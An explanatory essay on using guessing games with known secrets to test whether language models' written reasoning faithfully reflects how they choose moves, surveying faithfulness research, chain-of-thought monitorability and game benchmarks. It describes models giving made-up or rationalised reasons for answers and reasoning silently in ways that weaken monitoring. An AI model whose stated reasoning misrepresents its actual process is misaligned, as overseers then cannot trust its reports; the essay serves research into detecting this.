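# Using games with a known hidden state to test whether a language model's stated reasoning is faithful

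## What a game makes known and what faithfulness asks

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They can also explain an answer afterwards if a user asks. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether such stated reasoning faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. They found that models relied heavily on the written text in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

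Games with a hidden fact offer one way to study whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. In Twenty Questions, Wordle or poker, at least one player cannot see the secret, which may be an object, a word or a card. The experimenter can see it, and can often calculate what a player could justifiably conclude from the play so far. The experimenter can therefore compare what a model writes about the game with the facts of the game. It is harder to tell whether this comparison reveals anything about how the model chose its move.

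People want to rely on stated reasoning mostly because they need to supervise AI systems. Companies now deploy models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one model reviews an agent's actions and written plans. AISI uses the term "monitorability" for how well this can work, and its *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which an observer can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), and says the company has so far relied on chains of thought as part of it.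 Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes the chain of thought as a boon for safety researchers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, had already described the opportunity to monitor chains of thought as fragile.

One reason to trust a model's written reasoning is that some problems are too hard for it to solve without writing, so the relevant information has to pass through the text. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) adds that this shows only that the information is there, not that people can understand it. The range of problems that require writing is also shrinking. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was able in AISI's tests to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong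 student about 40 minutes, with no written working, while earlier models had reached about 6 minutes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) acknowledges that such advances cast doubt on the future of reading chains of thought, though its experiments suggest that training can make the text more informative. Many deductions in a guessing game are short, so a current model may well be able to make them without writing anything, and the reasoning it does write may then play no part in its choice of moves.

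### Faithful, correct and consistent

Much later work takes its definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge uses one to decide whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so none is perfectly faithful, and it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

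A statement is correct if it is true of the game or follows from the evidence. Correctness is separate from faithfulness, but people confuse the two often enough that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) repeats researcher Oana-Maria Camburu's warning that a faithful explanation is not the same as a sound argument for the right answer. Statements are consistent if they can all be true at once and are compatible with the player's moves.

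A small game shows that these properties can occur separately. The secret is a whole number from 1 to 8. A model asks whether it is above 4 and whether it is even. Both answers are yes, which leaves 6 and 8. The model guesses 6, which is right. Suppose it wrote beforehand that 6 and 8 remained and that it was picking one at random. It described the game correctly, but if it names 6 every time 6 is available, it did not pick at random and its stated reason is made up. Now suppose it wrote instead that the answers ruled out 8, so only 6 was left. That is a mistake, but if it actually led the model to guess 6, the stated reasoning is faithful, and a reader can see from it where the model went wrong. In both cases the guess fits the text before it, so a simple check that the two are consistent would pass both.

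In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to count right answers with unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers with faithful reasoning on ordinary question-answering tasks. Two experts labelled over a thousand chains of thought from four models. They judged 185 of the 790 chains that ended in a right answer unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 that ended in a wrong answer faithful. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the labels rest on signs visible in the text, such as skipped steps. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The counts are therefore better evidence that correctness and faithfulness can differ than of how often they do.

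Consistency has been more disputed, because most practical tests rely on it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the usual tests measure only whether a model's outputs agree with each other. They say faithfulness requires this agreement, but a model's answer and explanation could match even if different internal processes produced them. When they ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests gave different results. *Position* (2026) proposes training models for self-consistency and likewise treats several faithfulness tests as forms of it.

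*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) offers a reply. If changing part of the input shifts the model's output, the experimenter has learned something about the process, namely that the output depends on that part. An explanation can then reflect the dependence or leave it out. This seems right as far as it goes. If changing the host's second answer from "even" to "odd" moves the model's guess from 6 to 7, then the guess depended on that answer, and an explanation that never mentions it omits a real influence. But the change does not show how the answer affected the guess.

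Inconsistent answers don't necessarily mean that a model's stated reasoning is unfaithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models the same comparison question in both directions and found contradictory answers, each with its own supporting argument. They interpreted most of these as rationalisation, but allowed that a change of wording might lead a model to recall different facts, in which case each argument could accurately describe how the model reached that answer.

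### Three guessing games

In Twenty Questions, the host thinks of an object and the guesser asks the host up to twenty yes-or-no questions about it. The guesser wins by naming the object in time. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^20 possibilities, a little over a million.

Mastermind replaces the object with a code, usually a row of four pegs in any of six colours. Colours can repeat, so there are 6^4 = 1,296 possible codes. The guesser proposes a full row. The host returns one black marker for each peg with the right colour in the right place, and one white marker for each further peg whose colour belongs somewhere else in the row. The guesser has a fixed number of attempts to match the code.

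Wordle's secret is a common five-letter English word, and the player has six guesses, each of which must be a word. After each guess, the game colours every letter green (right letter, right place), yellow (in the word, but elsewhere) or grey (absent). If the guess contains a letter twice and the secret contains it once, one copy can be coloured and the other grey. Cunanan and Thielscher (2023), in *On Optimal Strategies for Wordle and General Guessing Games*, walk through a real puzzle. The first guess, TARES, was grey except for a yellow S, so the word contained an S, but not at the end. The second, SPOIL, turned S and O green. The player solved the puzzle on the fourth guess.

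### Secret, candidate set and process

People who call a game's hidden fact its "ground truth" can mean several things. The plainest is the secret itself. Another is the candidate set, which contains every secret still compatible with the rules and all the answers so far. Cunanan and Thielscher define it exactly. Let S be the set of allowed secrets, and let a(g, s) be the response that the rules prescribe for guess g when the secret is s. After guesses g₁ to gₙ and responses r₁ to rₙ, the candidate set is

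C = { s in S : a(gᵢ, s) = rᵢ for every i from 1 to n }.

A computer can find the secrets that are still possible by going through S and striking out every secret that would have produced a different response. If a Mastermind player opens with red, red, blue, blue and gets no markers, the code contains neither colour, and 4^4 = 256 of the 1,296 codes remain. Wordle's original list had only 2,315 secrets, so filtering it is also quick. This method works for Twenty Questions only if the experimenter fixes the list of objects and the answer to each question in advance.

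A claim about the secret can be true while a similar-sounding claim about the candidate set is false. In the number game, "it isn't 8" is true because the secret is a different number, but "the answers rule out 8" is false because 8 is still a candidate. A checker that used only the secret would reward lucky assertions and penalise sound reasoning that ended in an unlucky guess.

The game does not reveal the process inside the model. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using reference answers to test faithfulness at all, since an explanation of a wrong output should be open to the same test as an explanation of a right one. The secret and the candidate set are reference answers. These answers can show whether a model's stated reasons for a move are correct, but correct reasons may have played no part in the model's choice.

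Even with an open model, where a researcher can record every activation (the numbers the network computes as it processes text), those numbers are unlabeled, and someone still has to establish which of them, if any, amount to having ruled out red. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that tests of faithfulness use proxies because nobody can observe the decision process directly, and that each proxy brings its own assumptions. Sun also trained models to score better on particular faithfulness measures and found that the gains did not reliably carry over to other measures, which suggests that the measures capture different properties.

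Researchers can test faithfulness by changing something and watching the result. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) provides a very clean example. The researchers trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps around at 97, always written with one intermediate step. From 2 × 9 − 19, for example, the network should write 18 − 19 and then 96. A network that writes this correctly might be computing 96 from the intermediate step, but it might just as well be computing it directly from the original problem. The written line is the same either way, so the researchers replaced the first number of the intermediate step with a random one. If 50 replaces 18, a network that uses the step will answer 31, while one that skips it will still answer 96. Networks trained on clean data did use the step, but they began to skip it once the training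 data contained enough errors in the intermediate steps.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states the same idea more generally. Reasoning is faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written text, and unfaithful when the prompt affects the answer directly, bypassing the text. In a game, the prompt is the rules and the game's answers so far, and the answer is the model's next move. Hint tests look for one such direct path by planting a clue to the answer in the prompt and checking whether a model that uses the clue says so. This account suits reasoning written before the move. An explanation written afterwards cannot have affected the move, so it can only be judged on whether it accurately describes the process that produced the move.

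### Guesser, host and player with a private card

How much the experimenter can check depends on the model's role. When the model is the guesser, the experimenter can check each deduction it writes against the candidates remaining at that moment. The guess itself gives less evidence, because a guess that cannot be the secret may still be a good one. Cunanan and Thielscher allow such guesses because they may divide the remaining candidates better than any real candidate would. If the model makes one and writes "this could be the word", that statement is false, but "this will narrow things down" may be true.

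When a model states a false deduction, it may have made an honest mistake that led to its move, or it may have made up a reason to go with the move. Because the two are hard to tell apart in wrong answers, Arcuschin and colleagues excluded all wrong answers when they studied mathematics and science problems. That filter does not work well for guessing games, where most guesses are wrong even under perfect play.

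A model that hosts the game answers questions or scores guesses. If the experimenter has given it the secret, they can check whether each reply is true. If they have only asked it to think of something, there may be no secret, and they can check only whether the replies are consistent with each other.

In poker and hidden-role games, a player holds a private card or role and has to infer what the others hold. The experimenter can check what the model says about its own card against the deal, and what it says about the other players against the log. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) scores guesses about the opponent's card in a form of Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game. It also scores guesses about the secret word and the odd player out in The Chameleon, a party game in which every player but one knows the word.

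Beliefs about other players come in degrees, so a fair check needs probabilities. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) collected them in a chess variant where each side can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another, and capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated how likely various enemy pieces were to be royal, while the program logged which piece actually was. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a one-half probability of being royal, and only one was. Selection may explain some of the gap between the stated probabilities and the results, because a piece that the opponent leaves open to capture is less likely to be royal.

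That is a striking failure of correctness, and an evaluation that recorded only wins would have missed it, but it is much weaker evidence about faithfulness. A model that captures a piece it has just called probably royal is acting in line with its words, and the mistaken belief may be what led to the capture. The model may instead have preferred the capture for some other reason and stated a probability that fit this preference. The log can't distinguish these two cases. Knowing the hidden state is therefore not enough, and anyone using games as evidence also has to work out which failures of faithfulness a game can expose and which look the same as faithful play.

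## Choosing the game: what existing evaluations score

Researchers have tested language models on guessing games since the first months of ChatGPT, mostly to measure how well the models play. Most of these evaluations score the result and discard the reasoning, so anyone who wants to reuse the games to test faithfulness should first check what each one scores.

### Wins and turns

*Chatbots as Problem Solvers* (Noever and McKee, 2023) tested the December 2022 version of ChatGPT on Twenty Questions and reported a correct guess in 94% of sixteen games. That figure includes six games in which ChatGPT answered the questions instead of asking them.

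Clembench, a suite of dialogue games that a group at the University of Potsdam has run since 2023, is more systematic. It has three versions of Wordle: the plain game, one that adds a clue to the word's meaning, and one that adds both the clue and a second player who comments on each guess before it counts. A program checks the format and works out the letter feedback. The *clembench* paper (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) prints part of a game in which GPT-4 received the clue "display" and guessed "screen", explaining that the word has five letters, when it has six. The program rejected the guess for its length, and GPT-4 tried "panel" instead. The false explanation did not affect its quality score, which depends only on how quickly the player finds the word. A study of faithfulness would focus on that explanation, because GPT-4 may have miscounted, or it may have picked "screen"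 to fit the clue and added the remark about length because the rules asked for five letters.

By 2025 the best model on the clembench leaderboard was OpenAI's o3-mini. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) gives o3-mini an average quality score of 82.23 over four games, compared with 86.93 for human players. The human players scored 72 on Wordle itself. Wordle has since become easy for strong models. On Snorkel AI's *SnorkelWordle*, which uses 100 uncommon words, GPT-5 won 94% of games and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) won 91%. Snorkel AI has now archived the benchmark.

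Several groups use the same games for training. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (*Training a Generally Curious Agent*, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten tasks, including Twenty Questions, Wordle and Mastermind, and measured the share of games won and the number of turns. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, 2026) gave models three attempts at the same Mastermind puzzle, with three guesses in each. Qwen3-8B solved 27% of puzzles on the third attempt before this training and 59% after it. The larger Qwen3-14B, after training, matched GPT-5.2 on the average over Mastermind and a maze task.

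Low scores in such games need careful interpretation, because the rules may put a high score out of reach. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), the Mastermind code has three different digits from 1 to 6, which makes 120 possible codes, and the player has three guesses. Each guess can produce at most nine different responses, one of which is a win. The first guess can therefore solve one code, the second at most 8 and the third at most 64, for a total of 73. Even a perfect player wins at most 61% of these games. According to *Permutation Wordle* (2026), Donald Knuth showed that five guesses are always enough to solve the original game, which has 1,296 codes.

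Partial credit makes the outcome even harder to interpret. The Mastermind task in *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) scores players on their best single guess, with half credit for a right digit in the wrong place. If the code is 1 2 3, an opening guess of 1 3 4 guarantees at least half marks, whatever the player deduces afterwards.

*Do You Get the Hint?* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2025) reports low model scores on the board game Concept, in contrast to the high scores on Wordle. In Concept, a player points to icons to suggest a word or phrase, and the others guess it. Humans found the answer in over 90% of rounds, while none of the seven models tested exceeded 40%. Those models were in the same class as Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS-120B, so the result doesn't establish that Concept is hard for the leading models of late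 2026.

All these scores depend only on the moves, so deleting every explanation from the logs, or replacing it with one from another game, would not change any model's win rate. A model whose explanations guided its guesses can therefore get the same score as one whose explanations had no effect on them.

### Questions, candidate lists and deductions

A finer measure asks how much each question or guess narrowed things down. When the candidate set is known and every candidate is equally likely, the information gained is

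log₂(number of candidates before ÷ number of candidates after).

The Mastermind opening that cut 1,296 codes to 256 gained about 2.3 bits of information. Twenty Questions over an open vocabulary has no fixed list of possible answers to count, so *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain in two ways.

The first estimate starts from the objects in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and keeps those that match at least one property implied by the host's answer. It then applies the formula above. If the database doesn't list a spoon as metal, the answer "it's metallic" can remove the spoon even when the spoon is the secret. For the second estimate, another language model reads each question and answer and rates how strongly they support concepts such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". A rating r multiplies the concept's weight by e^r, so a rating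 of 0.9 multiplies it by about 2.5. The researchers then rescale the weights to add up to one and measure how far the distribution has moved (its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous one).

The second estimate predicts success well. Over 858 games, a rise of one standard deviation in the estimate was associated with a 43% fall in expected game length, compared with 19% for the ConceptNet version. But it tracks the beliefs of the model doing the rating, so it can show that a question was useful but not why the guesser asked it.

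In *GameArena*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the guesser's own beliefs. People thought of an object and answered yes-or-no questions from models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Afterwards, the researchers restored the conversation to each round and asked the model for a ranked list of possible objects. They scored how often the list contained the secret, how early the secret appeared, and how evenly the model's next question split the list from the round before.

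Hu and colleagues overstate what this shows when they describe it as uncovering the model's hidden reasoning. The model wrote each list in response to a new request, and nothing shows that it was using such a list when it chose its question. The even-split score is the most useful of these measures for faithfulness because it compares stated candidates with an actual move. But any sensible question will tend to split any sensible list, whether or not the list guided the question.

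A few evaluations score conclusions in the reasoning itself. *AVCORP* (2026) uses a game with two secretly Evil players and checks whether reasoning traces name exactly those two. The reference traces were right in 92.9% of 238 games, compared with an expected 28.9% for random guessing among the pairs that the quest results allow. In the other 17 games, the traces named wrong pairs that the quest results still allowed, and a checker that used only the true roles would mark these down. *Observer, Not Player* (2025) has models such as o3 and GPT-4o-mini watch a game and infer the players' strategies, and measures how far their predictions are from the truth in each round. MastermindEval and ABBEL are also relevant to a guesser's deductions.

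These evaluations assess the reasoning more directly, but they score whether it is correct. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses a trace as evidence also test and report whether it represents the model's decision process. None of the evaluations in the table below uses such a test as its main score.

| Evaluation | Model's role | Is feedback exact? | Can a tester compute the candidate set? | Is reasoning scored? |
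|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalamalasetti and colleagues: Wordle variants | Guesser; critic in one variant | Yes, for the letters | Yes from the letters, but not from the clue to the meaning | No |
| Tajwar and colleagues: Twenty Questions | Guesser | No, a model answers | No | No |
| Tajwar and colleagues: Wordle and Mastermind | Guesser | Yes | Yes | No |
| Snorkel AI: Wordle | Guesser | Yes | Yes, with a fixed word list | No |
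| Lin and colleagues: Mastermind | Guesser | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hutson and colleagues: GuessingGame | Guesser; other copies host and check | No, a model answers | Only an estimate | No, only the questions |
| Hu and colleagues: Akinator | Guesser | No, a person answers | No | Partly, through lists written afterwards |
| Gevers and Daelemans: Concept | Guesser | Only for right or wrong; people choose the clues | No | No |
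| *AVCORP*: hidden roles | Reasoner about the players' roles | Yes, for quest results | Yes, for pairs of Evil players | Yes, against the true roles |

In nearly every row, the model is the guesser. The Multi-Turn Puzzles version of Twenty Questions and *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), which uses a game related to Mastermind, both show that other problems arise when the model hosts.

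### When another model gives the feedback

With programmed feedback, the secret always stays in the candidate set, but a host model can remove it by answering a question wrongly. Suppose the secret is "whale" and the host answers no to "Is it a mammal?" A guesser that then writes "so it isn't a whale" has made a sound deduction from a false answer. A checker that tests the statement only against the secret will mark it false, while one that uses the log of answers will mark it correct.

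If a host answers each question correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it answers all twenty questions correctly in about 67% of games. At 95% accuracy, that falls to 36%.

Tajwar and colleagues ran into a related problem and found programs more reliable than models in games with fixed rules. They also used a further judge, either a model or a program, to remove failed games that the environment had labelled as wins. The guesser wrote out its reasoning only in the tasks with programmed feedback. Twenty Questions had a model as host and no written reasoning, so its logs are unsuitable for a faithfulness test for two reasons.

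Some newer versions of Twenty Questions have the same weakness. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, used GPT-4o both to host the game and to judge the guesses of small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. They checked the judge's reliability, but a wrong answer from the host would already have misled the guesser. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) also uses a model to answer the questions, and its prompt forbids the guesser from adding any reasoning to a question.

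Giving the guesser a list of words only partly helps. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, describe a clembench game of this kind, in which the other player, also a model, still answers each question yes or no. A tester can avoid relying on that model's answers by also fixing a menu of questions and having people check every answer beforehand, but this makes the game less open-ended. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) makes a similar trade-off in a word game, limiting each choice to between three and eight options so that ideal and random play can be calculated exactly.

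### Drawing the secret and disguising the game

The tester should have a program draw the secret at random from a stated list. People who choose by hand tend to pick obvious secrets. Noever and McKee's, for example, included a dog, a car and a chicken. A model that guesses typical objects will do well on such a set without much deduction. Random drawing also gives every candidate a known probability, so the tester can check claims about likelihood, such as "the code probably contains green", as well as claims about what is possible.

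The guesser needs to know the word list, or at least how it was made. Snorkel AI chose uncommon words to avoid trivial targets, but a model that knows ordinary Wordle may expect common ones. It could then misjudge which words are likely, even if its judgement would be reasonable in the usual game.

Models can play familiar games from memory. In Snorkel AI's sample game, Claude Opus 4 first lists popular starting words, including ADIEU, CRANE and STARE, then chooses SLATE, giving the reason that its letters are common. This is correct Wordle advice, but players have published it many times, so the model might have picked SLATE from habit and recited the reason. Snorkel AI tracks common first guesses for signs of strategies learned in advance. A tester can also leave the first move out of the analysis or have a program make it.

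Models can keep using memorised reasoning after a puzzle has changed. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave models riddles with and without a trick, and scored the answer and the reasoning separately. Claude Opus 4.6 used trick-style reasoning in about 78% of trials without a trick, and GPT-5.4 in about 68%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 3%, so each model should be tested for this separately.

One remedy is to disguise a known game, as in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), which includes obfuscated versions of chess, checkers and others. Changing only the names may not be enough, because a capable model can recognise Mastermind whatever colours it uses. Changing the feedback rule disguises the game better, but the model may misunderstand the new rule. Asking it to score a few sample guesses before play would reveal this. The prompt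 also has to avoid strategy advice. The *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* task gives the model a "playbook" with the advice that a guess is useful only if it fits all the earlier feedback. A model can repeat this advice however it actually chooses its guesses, and the advice overlooks guesses that are useful even though they cannot be the secret.

### Finding the right size

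The tester wants a game size at which the model fails without written reasoning, so that the text may affect the result, but succeeds with it, so that there is successful reasoning to study.

This calls for a game that comes in many sizes. In Permutation Wordle, the secret is an ordering of n different symbols, and the feedback shows only which positions are right. There are n! possible secrets, which is 24 for four symbols, 720 for six and 40,320 for eight. *Permutation Wordle* gives exact results for a strategy called CIRCULARSHIFT, which needs (n + 1)/2 guesses on average and never more than n. The strategy moves the misplaced symbols round in a circle, which takes very little reasoning, so whether a model wins whole games is a poor guide to choosing n here.

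A better test would show the model a finished log of guesses and feedback that leaves exactly one candidate, and ask for the secret. The tester prepares many such logs at each size and runs the model on each log twice. In one run the model may write at any length, and in the other it must give only the answer, with any hidden reasoning switched off. Plotting the two success rates against size shows at what size they diverge.

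*The Shared Word* made this kind of comparison on Dutch word puzzles in November 2026. The table gives accuracy in the paper's three conditions, from hardest to easiest, for the Sol and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| Condition | Sol without reasoning | Sol with maximum reasoning | Luna without reasoning | Luna with maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 9.7% | 10.3% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
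| Middle | 43.0% | 63.2% | 34.2% | 57.7% |
| Easiest | 68.0% | 87.5% | 54.5% | 78.0% |

Reasoning made almost no difference in the hardest condition. It helped in the other two, but Sol could already solve two-thirds of the easiest puzzles without it, so none of the three would suit a faithfulness test. Puzzles that depend on knowing words may never cleanly separate performance with reasoning from performance without it, because reasoning can't supply a word the model doesn't know. Puzzles that require a long chain of eliminations should work better. Replies were also capped at 2,048 tokens (word fragments), including hidden reasoning, which can make a model fail because it runs out of room.

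The two runs must use the same model. On Snorkel AI's Wordle test, Kimi-K2 won 54% of games and Kimi-K2-Thinking won 85%, but the models were trained separately, so we can't attribute the difference to writing alone.

A size that works for one model doesn't carry over to another either. In ARC Prize's autumn 2026 results for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that come without instructions, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%, while Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81%. Unfamiliar rules no longer make a game hard for the strongest models. These models are also getting better at working without written reasoning, so a tester has to repeat the comparison for every new model, and may find that a game that required written reasoning in spring no longer does by winter.

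A clear gap between a model's scores with and without written reasoning shows that the writing helps. This matters because reasoning seems to be more faithful when a task requires it. But the extra text might help only by giving the model more steps in which to compute. To find out whether the content matters, the tester has to change the text and see whether the move changes.

### Full reasoning and summaries

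That kind of editing requires the original text, and many providers of leading models show only a summary of it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) studied Matching Pennies, a game in which a player does best by being unpredictable, and searched the models' reasoning for set phrases, such as a statement that the model cannot randomise. The study had the full reasoning for models with openly released weights, but only the provider's summary and the visible reply for the frontier models. It acknowledges that its counts for the frontier models measure what appears in the summary.

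If such a phrase appears less often for a frontier model, the model may have had the thought less often, or the summary may have dropped it. In a guessing game, a summary could leave out a wrong deduction that the model later corrected. It could also change "red is unlikely" to "red is ruled out", and a checker would then count an error the model never made.

A tester also can't edit a summary to see whether the move changes, because the model chose its move after producing its full reasoning, and the summary played no part in that choice. Feeding an altered summary back in only tests how the model responds to a new prompt.

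Models with open weights avoid the problem, but they are usually some months behind the best systems. For a closed model, the tester can switch hidden reasoning off, where the provider allows it, and ask the model to reason in its visible reply. The reasoning then comes before the move, although the model may reason differently than it does in normal use. If hidden reasoning stays on, the tester should treat the visible reasoning as an explanation written after the move was chosen, because it may be one.

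## When the model guesses: checking each stated deduction

With a suitable game and the model's full reasoning, a tester can check each claim the guesser writes. After each answer, a program works out the candidate set. The tester splits the reasoning that precedes the next guess into claims about the secret, such as "there is a 4" or "it doesn't start with 2", and the program tests each claim against every candidate. A claim is entailed if it holds for all the candidates, possible if it holds for only some, and contradicted if it holds for none. Finally, the tester checks whether the guess fits the claims.

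### A game with 24 codes

In a small version of Mastermind, the code has three different digits from 1 to 4, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible codes. Suppose the secret is 142 and the guesser opens with 123. The 1 is in place, the 2 belongs elsewhere and the 3 is absent, so the host reports one digit in place and one misplaced. Six codes would have produced that reply: 134, 324, 142, 243, 421 and 413. The guesser tries 134 and gets the same reply, this time because the 1 is in place and the 4 is misplaced. Only 324 and 142 fit both replies.

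| Claim about the code | Holds for 142? | Holds for 324? | Label | True of the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contains 4 | Yes | Yes | Entailed | Yes |
| It starts with 1 | Yes | No | Possible | Yes |
| It ends in 4 | No | Yes | Possible | No |
| It is 142 | Yes | No | Possible | Yes |
| It has 3 in the middle | No | No | Contradicted | No |

The guesser could have deduced the 4 after one guess. The first reply showed that only two of the digits 1, 2 and 3 are in the code, so the remaining digit has to be 4. "It starts with 1" is also true, but the log gives no reason to prefer it to the alternative.

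With exact feedback, entailed claims are always true and contradicted claims always false, while possible claims can be either.

The checker also has to record how strongly the model states each claim. "The code could be 142" is right. "The code must be 142" names the right code but is unwarranted, because the evidence still allows other codes. For claims between "could" and "must", the candidate set gives an exact probability if a program drew the secret at random. After the first guess, four of the six candidates contain a 1, so "it probably contains 1" is sound. Only two of the six start with 1, so "it probably starts with 1" is unsound, even though the secret does start with 1.

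In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write graded claims like these while playing text adventures. Each claim carries one of seven labels, from "confirmed" down to "unknown". Over an episode, the share of claims marked "confirmed" grew from 21% to 52%, and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, fell from 0.40 to 0.28. A score based on outcomes depends partly on luck, because a well-judged "probable" will sometimes turn out false. In a guessing game, the tester can avoid this by comparing the model's label with the share of candidates for which the claim holds.

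### From sentences to claims

Turning free text into claims that a program can test is the hardest part to automate. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) does this for general reasoning. A language model translates each step into formal logic, and a solver reports whether what came before entails the step, contradicts it, or does neither. If a step doesn't follow, the system looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense. It marks steps it can't express in logic as untranslatable.

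Most chains failed this check. The pass rate was 45.2% on ProofWriter, a set of small logic problems, and 15.2% on a set of tax-law questions. But about three-fifths of the failed chains on ProofWriter and nearly four-fifths of those on the tax-law questions had the right answer, so a failed check is weak evidence that the reasoning went wrong.

Guessing games make the job easier because the rules and the log supply all the premises, and a few types of claim cover most of what a guesser writes about a code: which digits it contains, where they go, and which codes remain. The translator still has to recognise suppositions ("suppose the 1 is in place") and claims that the model later takes back, so the tester should check a sample by hand.

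A model can also score well by repeating the host's replies, because every such claim is entailed. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) addresses this in logic puzzles by checking whether each step adds something new, as well as whether it follows and is consistent with the final answer. A model can also avoid errors by hedging. Tajwar and colleagues' Mastermind prompt tells the player not to assume anything about a particular digit without strong reasons from the feedback. A model that follows this advice by writing "possibly" everywhere will make few errors, but also few definite claims that the tester can check. It's worth reporting how many new, definite claims a model makes alongside the share that are sound.

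Ansell and Toney-Wails (2026), in *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning*, scored stated deductions in the board game Clue, where players work out which suspect, weapon and room cards are in a hidden envelope. Their paper describes the scoring in two ways, as comparing each deduction with where the card really is and as checking whether the deduction contradicts what has happened in the game. A guess that happens to be right passes under either description, because neither involves checking whether the evidence was enough to establish it.

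The results are still informative about faithfulness. In some games, a program tracked which cards each player could hold and put this table in the model's prompt, along with the solution once only one was left. With the table, GPT-4o-mini named 96% of the envelope cards correctly in its final accusations, up from 24% without it. Yet about a fifth of its stated deductions were incorrect in both cases (2.39 out of 11.72 per game without the table and 1.67 out of 8.50 with it), so the model probably took its accusations from the table. By contrast, the incorrect share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's deductions fell from 23% to 2%.

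### MastermindEval

*MastermindEval* (Golde, Haller and colleagues, 2025) tests models on Mastermind in three formats. In the first, the model plays a whole game with up to 12 guesses. In the second, it sees a log of guesses and replies that leaves exactly one possible code, and it has one attempt to name that code. The researchers generated over 30,000 such logs using Donald Knuth's Mastermind strategy. The third format is multiple choice, and the model writes nothing. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each code offered and take the most probable as its answer.

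They also counted "perfect games", in which the model narrows the candidates to one and names that code on its next guess. The table gives three models' results for the smallest game (two positions, four colours) and the standard game (four positions, six colours).

| Model | Whole game: small | Whole game: standard | Finished log: small | Finished log: standard | Perfect games: small | Perfect games: standard |
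|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 85% | 30% | 50% | 3% | 42% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% | 62% | 3% | 67% | 9% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 86% | 99% | 99% | 96% | 78% |

GPT-4o won a third of the standard games but named the code from a finished log only 3% of the time. Golde and colleagues suggest that models may need extra guesses to reach the code, which they can make in a whole game but not when given a finished log.

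When only one candidate is left, the tester can judge the guess strictly, because any other guess wastes a turn. But these positions are poor for judging claims, because every true statement about the code is also entailed, so a sound deduction and a lucky assertion get the same label. To tell them apart, the tester needs positions with at least two candidates, such as the one with 324 and 142.

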